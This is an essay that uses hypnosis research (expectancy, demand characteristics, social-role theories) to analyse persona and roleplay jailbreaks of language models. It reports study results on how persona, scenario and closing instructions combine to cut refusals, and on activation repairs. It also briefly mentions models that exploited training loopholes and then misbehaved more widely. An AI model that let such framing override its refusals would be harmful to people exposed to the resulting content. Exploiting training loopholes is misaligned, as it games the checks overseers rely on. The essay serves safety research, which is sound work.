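It is less clear why expecting something should produce it. Kirsch suggests that there may be no further psychological step, just as there is none between deciding to raise an arm and raising it. In *The Response Set Theory of Hypnosis* (2001), he adds that an expectancy is also a brain state, which causes the bodily changes. *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* (Zahedi, Lynn and Sommer, 2024) offers a more detailed mechanism, based on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its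 sensory input. On this view, the brain moves a hand by predicting the sensations of a moving hand and discounting the evidence that the hand is still, and reflexes then move the hand as predicted. The paper proposes that people respond to suggestions by simulating the suggested sensations while turning down the signals that contradict them. *Response Expectancy and the Placebo Effect* (2018), a later restatement of Kirsch's theory, welcomes this kind of predictive account.

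### Correlations and staged successes

Early studies found only moderate correlations between how strongly people expected to respond to hypnosis and how strongly they did. Kirsch reports that later studies found correlations as high as 0.71 and 0.84. The higher figure would mean that expectancy accounts for about 70% of the variation between people. But a correlation can arise because people already know how suggestible they are. Asking people what they expect may also make them want to act consistently with their answer, which is partly why *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness* left the question out.

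Experiments that change people's expectations are more informative. Young and Cooper told one group that hypnotised people spontaneously forget the session, and another group that they don't. These claims about hypnotised people in general changed what the volunteers expected of themselves, with 48% of the first group expecting to forget, compared with 15% of the second. After hypnosis, 37% of the first group and 10% of the second had amnesia. Across both groups, amnesia affected three-quarters of those who had expected it and nobody who hadn't.

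In 1989 Wickless and Kirsch went further and staged false successes. They suggested to volunteers that colours and sounds would change, then used hidden coloured lights and a tape recorder to produce the changes. When the volunteers later took a standard test of twelve suggestions, 73% scored in the high range (nine or more), the rest scored in the middle range, and none scored low. *Modification of suggestibility*, an overview of attempts to make people more responsive, reports that merely telling volunteers that a questionnaire had shown them to be above average did not work. The gain from the staged successes persisted after the researchers revealed the trick, as the loop would predict, because by then the volunteers had real successes to base their expectations on.

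Other attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. *The Roles of Response Expectancies, Baseline Experiences, and Hypnotizability* (Cardeña and Terhune, 2019) concludes that changing people's expectancies doesn't reliably make them more responsive. It also notes that magnetic brain stimulation and nitrous oxide can increase responses to suggestion in ways that expectancy doesn't explain.

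### The same recordings with different labels

Hypnotic inductions have little in common. Charcot used gongs and flashing lights, many modern hypnotists encourage relaxation, and some researchers have had subjects pedal an exercise bike. Kirsch concluded that the only thing inductions share is the label "hypnosis", which sets people's expectations. If he is right, a sham induction should work when people believe it is hypnosis, and a conventional induction should lose much of its effect when people don't believe it is.

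In *Gamma power and beta envelope correlation are potential neural predictors*, Farahzadi, Alldredge and Kekecs (2024) tested this on 52 people who had never tried hypnosis. Everyone heard four six-minute recordings. Two were conventional inductions, one based on relaxation and one on confusion. The other two were shams, one of white noise and one of a story about the human body that supposedly contained hidden messages. The researchers described one recording of each type as hypnosis and the other as a control procedure that might be relaxing but could not hypnotise anyone. Participants rated how deeply hypnotised they expected to be, from 0 to 10, and afterwards how deeply hypnotised they had felt.

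| Recording and label | Average expected depth | Average reported depth |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, "hypnosis" | 6.70 | 5.71 |
| Sham, "hypnosis" | 6.42 | 4.90 |
| Conventional, "control" | 2.92 | 3.25 |
| Sham, "control" | 3.23 | 2.00 |

A sham labeled "hypnosis" therefore beat a conventional induction without the label. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.18 for the label and 0.03 for the type of recording.

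A fuller analysis of the experiment is less favourable to Kirsch. Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues (2025), in *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?*, analysed 46 of the participants and again found that the label mattered most. But conventional inductions still added about one point of depth after adjustment for the label and participants' expectations. This difference came mainly from the hidden-message story. When it was labelled "hypnosis", participants expected an average depth of 7.0, the same as for the relaxation recording, but they reported 3.6 for the story and 6.0 for relaxation. If only expectancy mattered, the two should have worked equally well.

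The researchers measured expectations only before people listened to the story, so expectations may have fallen while they listened. About 65% of participants said at the end that they had suspected some deception. The advantage of conventional inductions disappeared in the 100 trials where the deception seemed to have worked, but those trials are only about half the data. Among trials with the same stated expectation, the label still added about 1.7 points. Either a single rating measures expectancy poorly or the label has another effect, such as giving people an idea of what they ought to report.

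An earlier study by Gandhi and Oakley found a similar pattern in responsiveness to suggestions, which is distinct from reported depth. They gave two groups the same induction, but for one group they called it relaxation and removed all mention of hypnosis. The relaxation group became modestly more responsive to eight test suggestions, while the group that heard the word "hypnosis" became much more responsive.

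### The variation that expectancy leaves over

Kirsch's critics mostly accept that expectancy matters, but doubt that it explains most of the difference in how people respond to suggestion. Cardeña and Terhune cite one study in which expectancy accounted for about 11% of the variation in suggestibility, and another in which it accounted for 25% of the variation in response to a suggestion of pain relief. In a third, a correlation of 0.42 between expectancy and suggestibility fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for how people responded to suggestions without hypnosis. Those volunteers may have been predicting responses they would have had anyway.

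In 2006, Benham and colleagues tested the loop directly by repeatedly asking people about their expectations during a standard hypnosis test. Expectations and responses influenced each other, but weakly. The coefficients for expectancy were around 0.12, compared with 0.39 and 0.68 for an underlying trait. They also found "an abundance of variance" that expectancy could not explain, as quoted in *How Hypnosis Happens* by Barnier, Dienes and Mitchell.

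Barnier and colleagues also object that hypnotic responses often surprise the people who have them. They describe a woman who had received a suggestion to rub her earlobe after hypnosis when the experimenter said a particular sentence. When he said it, she watched her hand move towards her ear and looked puzzled. If her hand moved because she expected it to, her surprise is hard to explain.

Kirsch replied to the statistical objection in 1999 by suggesting that expectancy might still be the only immediate cause of the response, with measurement error producing the leftover variation. Another characteristic, such as a vivid imagination, could then matter by changing what people expect. He also allowed that an unidentified talent might be responsible instead. Crude ratings weaken correlations, but random error should largely cancel out in group averages, so it doesn't explain well why the hidden-message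 story and the relaxation recording produced such different results. The evidence favours the weaker claim that expectancy is one of several causes.

### The probability of the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. This is what people usually have in mind when they say that a model "expects" something. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this to estimate how likely a model is to refuse a prompt x, by adding up the probabilities of a set S of stock refusal phrases:

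P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), for every phrase y in S

If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.8 as the first word of its answer, and "cannot" a probability of 0.5 after "I", then "I cannot" contributes 0.4 to the total.

A high probability of refusing usually comes before a refusal, but only because the model picks its words according to these probabilities. In the account by Zahedi and colleagues, the predicted state of the hand at first conflicts with its actual state, which then changes to match the prediction. A model's probability of refusing has no such conflict to resolve because it is part of the process that produces the response, so it has little in common with response expectancy beyond the name.

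Still, something like Kirsch's loop does occur, because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and called this pattern shallow safety alignment. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a simple refusal was enough to make it about as safe as a trained one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes these opening tokens as indicators of a state that shapes the rest of the answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that the first refusing token usually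 appears within the first 20 tokens.

Developers train models on complete refusals, yet the effect is concentrated at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Once an answer has begun with an apology and a refusal, the model can already predict the rest easily, so training has little to correct there and changes the model's behaviour very little. The model learns how to begin a refusal but much less about how to switch to one partway through a harmful answer.

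This could explain part of the sudden change that a persona frame causes. A frame that makes an answer less likely to open with a refusal takes the model past the part of the answer that training changed most. But this explanation comes from how developers train models, and expectancy theory adds nothing to it. A volunteer's early success changes what the volunteer expects to experience, whereas an early token only changes the text, as it would if the model were continuing someone else's letter of apology. The opening also doesn't always determine the rest of the answer. When Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened refusal in Falcon-Mamba, some answers opened with a disclaimer and then complied.

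Training doesn't have to be shallow. In the *ShallowDefend* (2026) defence, the model writes an assessment and commits to a decision before it replies. The effect of training then spreads across the assessment and peaks around the decision.

### What a character would be likely to say

"Expectation" can also mean a model's representation of what a particular character would say, based on what it learned about such characters in pretraining. In the password game, the model might represent a treacherous steward as someone who gives secrets away. This expectation is about the steward, and it resembles response expectancy only if it becomes an expectation about the model's own behaviour, much as Young and Cooper's volunteers applied a claim about hypnotised people to themselves.

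An assigned character can change refusals without any such process. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) estimated how much various personas contributed to false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. Compared with the baseline, a Black persona multiplied the odds of refusal by about 14 and a White persona by about 9, while a male persona made almost no difference. Any mention of race probably made the request look sensitive. It seems unlikely that the models represented both Black and White people as unusually prone to refuse harmless requests. The choice of model affected refusals even more than the persona did.

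Research on training data provides a better test. Much online writing describes how AI systems might turn against people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model learns from such text that powerful AI systems tend to misbehave and then acts accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, but the researchers controlled the training text, so this is good evidence that the text caused the behaviour.

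*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to exploit loopholes in their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to stop the exploiting of loopholes from implying that the character doing it was bad.

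These findings resemble Young and Cooper's experiment quite closely. In both, people or models learn a generalisation about a group and then behave as its members supposedly do. But Young and Cooper also asked the volunteers what they expected of themselves, and found amnesia only in those who expected it. A misalignment score doesn't measure what a model expects of itself. Tice and colleagues' models may have formed an expectation about themselves, or the text may only have made certain behaviour more likely. Sarbin could also explain the result as role perception, with the AI assistant as the role.

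### Models that forecast their own refusals

A model's forecast of its own behaviour is the closest match to Kirsch's definition. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers and found that the skill carried over to datasets not used in training. Before this training, some models declined, saying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in several wordings. The models then received the same requests in fresh conversations. Their predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused in some wordings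 and answered in others. None of the four is a current frontier model.

Gondil also separated a model's ability to tell the two outcomes apart from any general tendency to predict refusal. The measure of ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of refused requests that the model had predicted it would refuse, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it had predicted it would refuse. The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% would score about 2.6, and the four models scored between 2.4 and 3.5. Llama's score of 3.29 was among the better ones, but its accuracy was low because it predicted refusal too often, including for many requests that it almost always answered.

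These forecasts match the model's behaviour at least as well as people's expectations match their responses to hypnosis. But the forecast could not have caused the behaviour here, because the model answered in a new conversation with no record of what it had predicted. The forecast and the refusal probably match because both come from the same trained network. Kirsch's critics similarly suspect that in people an underlying trait produces both the expectation and the response.

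To test whether a model's forecast affects its behaviour, researchers would need an equivalent of Wickless and Kirsch's hidden lights. In the password game, they could show a model false records of it keeping similar secrets, then check whether it became more likely to predict that it would keep this one and more likely to keep it. Because the model could also simply imitate the records, the researchers would need to compare records that changed its forecast with others that were just as easy to imitate but didn't change it.

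*ShallowDefend* reports a similar intervention, in which overwriting the decision a model had committed to changed the safety of its reply accordingly, in both directions. What a model has written about its coming answer can therefore influence the answer. In Kirsch's terms, though, deciding to refuse is an intention, whereas a response expectancy concerns something that will happen by itself. People can usually feel the difference between raising an arm and having it rise by itself. Nobody has shown that a model's refusals divide into intended and automatic ones, so even a forecast that changes a model's behaviour might not be a response expectancy.

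## Context framing: what the surrounding situation tells the subject and the model

Sarbin and Kirsch both explained hypnotic responses by something in the person, Sarbin by a talent for playing parts and Kirsch by an expectation. Other psychologists looked at the situation. A volunteer for a hypnosis study has usually heard something about it beforehand, and then meets a confident professional who plainly hopes for a result. Even before hearing the first suggestion, the volunteer has a fair idea of what a helpful person would do.

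A role-play frame also creates a situation for a language model, and researchers can separate its parts far more cleanly than those of a laboratory visit. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* describes an experiment that separated the parts of four frames. The character mattered, but probably less than the scenario and instructions around it.

### Volunteers who want the experiment to work

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes an experimenter who asked some acquaintances for a favour. When they agreed, the experimenter asked them to do five push-ups, and they typically replied "Why?" Other acquaintances, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, replied "Where?" to the same request.

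Orne wanted to know whether hypnotists have more control over people than ordinary experimenters do. To find out, he needed a task that people would refuse, or soon abandon, when they were not hypnotised. In one attempt, the experimenter gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In the next version, volunteers had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting another. They still continued for several hours, and said afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

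These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, but they show a problem with stories about the power of hypnosis. If volunteers will do almost anything an experimenter asks, a hypnotised volunteer's obedience is not evidence of a trance.

Orne thought that volunteers want to be good subjects, which usually means helping the experiment succeed, so they try to work out its purpose. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which subjects can infer what the experimenter expects. These include campus rumours, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner, the instructions and the procedure itself. For example, when volunteers take the same test before and after a treatment, it is obvious that the researchers expect a change.

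Like Sarbin, he thought that subjects mostly played their part without realising it, rather than simply faking. Very obvious cues can backfire, because subjects who know exactly what the experimenter hopes to find may overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, describes an experiment in which he and Gustafson deliberately changed these cues. Volunteers drew a numbered card and tried to hide the number from a lie detector that measured electrical changes in the skin. One group had heard that the machine fails only with psychopaths and habitual liars, so they had a reason to want to be detected. The other group had heard that highly intelligent, mature people could beat it. After the first round, the experimenter told a random half of each group that the machine had detected their number and the other half that it had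 failed.

In the second round, volunteers who had not got the result they wanted reacted more strongly to their number. Being caught made volunteers easier to detect if they had wanted to escape, but harder to detect if they had wanted to be caught, because they understood the situation differently. Nobody had told them how to react, and this would be a strange pattern to fake.

### Hypnosis as something people do

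The psychologist Nicholas Spanos based his theory of hypnosis on the social situation. As Knafo and Weinberger summarise it, people choose to take part in a socially defined activity, then narrow their attention and absorb themselves in whatever the hypnotist suggests. The hypnotist and the subject share a definition of the situation as hypnosis, in which arms rise by themselves. A subject who imagines a balloon tied to the wrist and lets the arm go up is pursuing a goal that makes sense under that definition. Under the same definition, the subject can interpret the result as the arm moving on its own.

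Spanos's theory overlaps with Sarbin's but puts less weight on talent. If Spanos is right, redefining the situation should change how a person responds even when their imagination and personality stay the same. The lie-detector experiment shows that something like this can happen outside hypnosis.

Knafo and Weinberger think much of this adjustment must be unconscious, whereas Spanos describes a deliberate choice. Their version better explains cases like that of the woman who watched in puzzlement as her hand moved towards her earlobe, but it is harder to refute, because almost any response could serve a goal the subject doesn't know about. Spanos's approach is most useful where it predicts which changes to the situation will matter.

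### How much an induction adds

The psychologist Theodore Barber tested one such change using a suggestibility scale that allows an experimenter to give the same suggestions after a standard induction, after instructions that urge people to try hard, or with no preparation. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Barber and Calverley*, he and David Calverley found that an induction made people no more suggestible than the motivational instructions did. This comparison is weakened by the fact that urging people to try hard also pressures them to say that they succeeded.

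Defenders of a hypnotic state also replied that highly responsive people might slip into hypnosis as soon as they hear a suggestion, even without an induction. The psychologist John Chaves answered that if this were true, anyone running any psychology experiment would have to keep checking that their subjects had not become hypnotised.

*Slipping into Trance* (Kirsch, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea on 136 students. About half received a standard induction. The others were told that the session was not hypnosis and that they should stay alert and pull themselves out of anything that felt hypnotic. Both groups then received the same seven suggestions.

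The induction group passed an average of 1.73 suggestions and the other group 1.20. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in how strongly they felt the suggested effects or how involuntary their responses seemed. They differed much more in how hypnotised they felt, with averages of 1.17 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Psychologists often express such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. For suggestions passed, d was 0.38, which Kirsch and colleagues regard as too small to matter much in practice. That seems slightly harsh, because although the increase was only half a suggestion out of seven, it was 44% of a low starting point.

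Older experiments found larger effects. A commentary on the website Cosmic Pancakes calculates a d of 0.80 from data that Weitzenhoffer and Sjoberg published in 1961. It also gives two figures for an experiment by Hilgard and Tart: 0.64 when comparing people with themselves, and 0.42 when comparing separate groups. The separate-group figures from the two experiments are close, at about 0.4. The larger figures come from people who were tested both with and without hypnosis. These people could guess that the researchers expected a change, and could produce one by holding back when they weren't hypnotised. Differences in how researchers calculate d may also account for some of the gap.

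An induction therefore seems to make people modestly more responsive. *Imaginative Suggestibility and Hypnotizability*, a review article, likewise concludes that people respond to suggestion almost as much without hypnosis as with it. An induction also does little to change who responds, since the correlation between responses with and without hypnosis in the 1961 data was 0.79.

An induction seems to have its largest effect on what people call the experience. In a smaller experiment, Kirsch and colleagues asked ten highly suggestible students to see colour in a grey pattern and grey in a coloured one. Nine felt hypnotised after an induction and none did without it, but the induction made no clear difference to how much colour they saw. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Still, "hypnosis" seems to describe a situation, and how people interpret their responses in it,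 better than it describes a special source of those responses.

*Does 'hypnosis' by any other name smell as sweet?* (Gandhi and Oakley, 2005) showed that the label also has some influence of its own. The situation can take effect even before the induction does. *Is Hypnotic Induction Necessary to Experience Hypnosis* recorded brain waves in 16 highly suggestible people and 15 with low suggestibility, all of whom knew their own scores and that hypnosis was coming. The highly suggestible group reported a much larger change in their state of consciousness, 6.9 out of 10 compared with 1.6, yet the power of their brain waves did not change between ordinary relaxation, the induction and the period after it. One possible reason is that they were already responding to the prospect of hypnosis when the recording began, though this kind of recording can also miss changes in how brain regions work together.

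### Taking a role-play frame apart

Researchers can apply Barber's method to models by holding a request constant, varying the text around it and counting the answers. In the password game, one piece of text might tell the model it is the castle's steward, another might set the scene at the gate, and a third, placed after the question, might specify what to write. If a model reveals the password when it receives all three, it could be responding to any of them.

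A model can also respond to demand characteristics, though this is less obvious than it is for human subjects. Orne thought that they were a problem only for people who study sentient beings with motives, since "Light rays do not guess the purpose of the experiment". But cues about the purpose of a text can affect a model's answers whether or not it has motives, because post-training rewards it for producing the kind of answer that a prompt calls for.

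*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. It paired 920 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with benign requests written to match. It also used four roleplay wrappers written for the study, all with professional or scholarly settings. Each wrapped prompt contained the same openly stated request as its plain version.

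The models refused 41.0 to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. With the wrappers, they refused 0 to 10.4% on average. Qwen3 refused almost every plain AdvBench request and none of the wrapped ones.

For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests came with a system message (a short standing instruction placed before the conversation) and the wrapped requests did not, so the wrapper was not the only difference between them. This problem does not affect the drop in Gemma's refusal rate on AdvBench from 52.7% to 4.2%, because Gemma's format has no place for a system message. The exact starting rates are also doubtful. For three of the models, a program counted refusals by looking for certain phrases. In another part of the study, where other language models judged the answers, Gemma refused 98.8% of a smaller set of plain AdvBench requests.

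That other part is more useful for comparing pieces of the frame, because the researchers treated the system message the same way throughout. They divided each wrapper into three pieces. The persona comes before the request and assigns a role and a job to do. The scenario introduces the request as part of an imagined or professional situation. The closing instructions come after the request and set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The researchers tested all eight combinations of these pieces. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining answers neither refused nor supplied harmful content.

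| Parts of the frame present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona, the scenario and the closing instructions each have little effect alone, but any two together have a large effect. With Qwen3 included and no persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

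These three figures understate how much the persona can matter, because it was the last of the three parts to be added, when most answers were already harmful and there was little room for an increase. In the three-model averages, adding the persona to just one other part raised harmful compliance by 24.5 points (with the closing instructions) or 31.2 points (with the scenario).

A fairer method is to average each part's contribution over all six possible orders of adding them. Using the table's figures, the persona contributes about 15 of the 66 points that the whole frame adds, the scenario 24 and the closing instructions 27. The persona therefore accounts for almost a quarter of the effect, though some of that may come from the job description that goes with the role.

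The parts can also partly substitute for each other. Without a persona, the scenario adds 35.0 points more when the closing instructions are present than when they are absent. With a persona, it adds 9.2 points less. Once a persona is in place, either the scenario or the closing instructions alone has a large effect.

All these figures depend on how the judges classified the answers. They marked about 16% of their labels as uncertain, and most of the uncertain answers counted as harmful. The researchers calculated that if every ambiguous or uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, the 38.4-point and 53.7-point effects would shrink but remain positive, whereas the persona's effect could be anywhere between −26.5 and 46.3 points. Such one-sided errors are unlikely, but the evidence for the persona's contribution is weaker than for the other two.

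In the table, the models refused equally often whether prompts combined a persona with a scenario or a scenario with closing instructions, but they gave harmful answers much more often with the second combination. It therefore helps to count harmful compliance separately from refusals. One likely reason for the difference is that the closing instructions specify what an answer should contain, so a model that doesn't refuse is less likely to write something vague or harmless.

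These effects are much larger than the effect of an induction on people. Students whom Kirsch and colleagues told to stay out of hypnosis passed about 17% of the suggestions, while those who had an induction passed 25%. The three models gave harmful answers to 14% of plain requests and 80% of fully wrapped ones. Although these percentages measure different things, the contrast suggests that people respond mostly to the suggestion itself, while these models respond mostly to the frame.

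### The request and the start of the answer

The same study looked for changes inside the models. A wrapper might make a model process a harmful request as if it were benign. Or the model might still process harmful and benign requests differently, but that difference might have less influence on how it begins its answer.

To tell these apart, the researchers measured activations at two places in the prompt. One was the request itself. The other was the short marker that opens the model's turn, the last thing the model processes before it writes. At each place they took the average activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for the matching benign ones. The result is a direction that represents how differently the model processes the two kinds of request. If r is this contrast for plain requests and δ is the contrast for wrapped requests, the score is

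score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / (‖r‖² + ε)

Here ⟨δ, r⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of δ and r, ‖r‖² is the same sum for r with itself, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If r is (4, 0) and δ is (1, 2), then ⟨δ, r⟩ is 4 and ‖r‖² is 16, so the score is 0.25, which means the wrapped contrast has a quarter of its original strength along the original direction. A score near 1 means the contrast is about as strong along that direction as it was without the wrapper.

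The study calls the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score at the start of the answer "refusal transfer". It compares requests that a model refused only when they were plain (reversed refusals) with requests it refused both times (retained refusals). The table gives the range of scores across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, with each model's scores averaged over the last quarter of its layers.

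| | Harmfulness retention | Refusal transfer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, reversed refusals | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, retained refusals | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, reversed refusals | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, retained refusals | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The contrast stays fairly strong at the request, whether or not the model later refuses. It is much weaker at the start of the answer, and weakest where the wrapper has reversed a refusal. The researchers call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is a proposed link between how the model distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones and how it refuses the harmful ones. Gemma, whose system message never changed, shows the same pattern as the others. Qwen3 also shows it for reversed refusals, but has no retained refusals for comparison.

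These models process text from left to right, which explains part of the pattern. Closing instructions that come after a request cannot affect the activations at the request, whether or not the model refuses. The difference between reversed and retained refusals is more informative, because both groups involved the same kinds of wrapper. That difference remained when the researchers measured both groups against a common reference and excluded wrappers with very few retained refusals. The scores are averages over many requests, so they do not show that a model recognised any particular request as harmful, though other evidence addresses that question.

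### Repairing the start of the answer

A weak contrast at the start of the answer might accompany the loss of refusal without causing it. The repair test checks this by restoring the contrast while leaving the prompt unchanged:

h ← h + α(r − δ)

Here h is one layer's activations at the marker that opens the model's turn, and α sets the strength of the change. In the earlier example, r − δ is (3, −2). With α at 1, adding this to the activations for wrapped harmful requests would change their contrast with benign ones from (1, 2) back to (4, 0).

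At the best layer and strength, the repair restored all the reversed refusals in Llama under all four wrappers, and between 71 and 100% of them in Gemma and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, the repair restored almost all of its refusals under two wrappers and almost none under a third. The opposite change, removing the contrast from plain harmful requests, could make Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 stop refusing most of them. In Qwen3, it lowered refusals by at most 6.4 points on AdvBench and 33.7 on HarmBench.

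This is good evidence that activations at the start of the answer can control refusal. It is weaker evidence of how well the repair works, because the researchers calculated the change from the same requests they tested it on and then picked the best results.

They tested the separate parts of the frame more carefully. They used one set of requests to calculate how adding each part shifts the activations at the start of the answer, then reversed that shift on a second set, though earlier analyses had already used most of the second set. Without a persona, reversing the scenario's shift lowered harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, and reversing the closing instructions' shift lowered it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. When all three parts were present, reversing the persona's shift made a clear difference only in Gemma, where harmful compliance fell by 16.1 points.

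These changes would make poor safeguards because reversing the scenario's shift also made the models refuse more benign requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Gemma then refused most requests, regardless of their content.

A narrower change in Llama looked better. The researchers took three attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the current position, and replaced their output with what they produce when the scenario is absent. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, and refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4. But under this frame, only about 14% of Llama's answers to benign requests had been useful before the change, and over half were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so there was little good behaviour to damage. The researchers also could not establish what the heads respond to, because the effect varied between wordings that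 should have meant the same thing.

The models are small and well behind the current frontier, and their size may affect the results. One of the wrappers cut the refusal rate on AdvBench from 87.9% to 8.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 95.0% to 64.8% for a 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model showed the same weakening at the start of the answer, so this internal pattern may carry over to larger models better than the failure rates do.

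### Roles that nobody assigns

In these experiments, a frame with no assigned character led to harmful answers about two-thirds of the time, while the assigned character alone raised harmful compliance by less than four points. "Persona jailbreak" is an adequate name for a family of prompts, but as an explanation it has the same fault as "trance". It attributes an effect that depends on the whole situation to the most striking part.

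This is a problem for a purely role-based account of persona jailbreaks. If models comply because they have taken on a role, assigning the role should matter most, and the rest of the frame should mainly support it. The results fit Spanos's account better. Compliance depends on how the whole situation defines the task, and a role is one of several ways to define it.

Roles still matter. Lu and colleagues found that assigning a model a role before a harmless question affected how it answered a harmful question on the next turn, and that steering models towards the Assistant persona made them safer.

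Sarbin's theory might also explain this result, because a scenario and a set of instructions can imply a role that nobody has assigned. If the password game ends with a request for the next page of a castle's secret records, the writer of that page is presumably someone who knows the secrets. Researchers could test this by giving a model the scenario and closing instructions without a persona, then measuring its position on Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis. If the model moved as far from the Assistant as it does with the full frame, role-taking could still explain the result. If it stayed close to the Assistant but still gave harmful answers, the situation would have changed its behaviour without changing its character.

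## Does a suggestion override a refusal or make the act seem permitted?

When a frame gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, the tendency to refuse may still be there but too weak to prevail. Alternatively, the frame may have changed what the request seems to be, so that it no longer triggers that tendency. Psychologists have had much the same dispute about hypnosis. According to Wagstaff (2008), in *Hypnosis and the Law*, most researchers now reject the popular view that hypnotised people are under the hypnotist's control and barely aware of what is going on, and so could be made to do things they find repugnant.

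In two early experiments, hypnotised people reached for dangerous snakes and threw acid at an assistant, while people who were not hypnotised shrank from doing so. Persona jailbreaks produce the same kind of evidence, with a model refusing a request in one setting and complying in another, and this evidence can mislead in the same ways.

### What an override would require

To show that a frame overrode a refusal, one would need four premises:

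1. The subject refuses the request in ordinary conditions.
2. The subject complies with the same request under the frame.
3. The subject sees the act as equally harmful both times.
4. Whoever makes the request presses equally hard for it both times.

Demonstrations usually establish the refusal and the compliance, but leave the audience to assume that the harm and pressure were equal in both cases. In *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, Orne (1962) describes how he showed lecture audiences that this is unwise. He would tell one student to take off his jacket, another to remove his shoes and two more to swap neckties. None ever refused. He pointed out that if he had hypnotised them first, the audience would have marvelled at how powerless they were.

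Orne also distinguished several ways hypnosis might lead someone to do harm. It might blunt people's judgement, so that they don't grasp what they are doing. It might alter what they perceive, so that they mistake a gun for a cigarette lighter. It might force them to do something they still find repugnant, the kind of override seen in popular fiction. Or the subject and the hypnotist might both believe that the subject can't resist, so the subject might feel no responsibility and agree to things that would normally cause guilt. Orne compared this to soldiers who follow destructive orders without much remorse.

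That shared belief exposes a gap in the argument. People who think someone or something else is to blame for an act may see it as just as harmful as before, feel no extra pressure, and still do it. All four premises would then be true, but hypnosis would have given these people an excuse without overpowering them.

For decades, both sides of the dispute could explain away any result that seemed to contradict them. Orne (1972) describes their positions in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior*. W. R. Wells held that subjects who refused were not hypnotised deeply enough, while Milton Erickson held that subjects who complied had wanted to all along. Results from language models can be explained away in the same manner. If a persona fails, one can say that a better one would have worked, and if it succeeds, that the model never really had a refusal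 to overcome.

### Snakes and acid

In 1939 L. W. Rowland told two deeply hypnotised people that a live rattlesnake in a box was a coil of rope, and asked them to pick it up. One reached for it and hit invisible glass. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more hypnotised people reached for the snake even though Rowland had not told them it was rope, and two threw what he had told them was dangerous acid at an assistant's face. He also asked 42 unhypnotised people to pick up the snake, and all but one were frightened and kept away from the box. In 1952 P. C. Young reported that seven of eight hypnotised subjects did things they recoiled from when awake.

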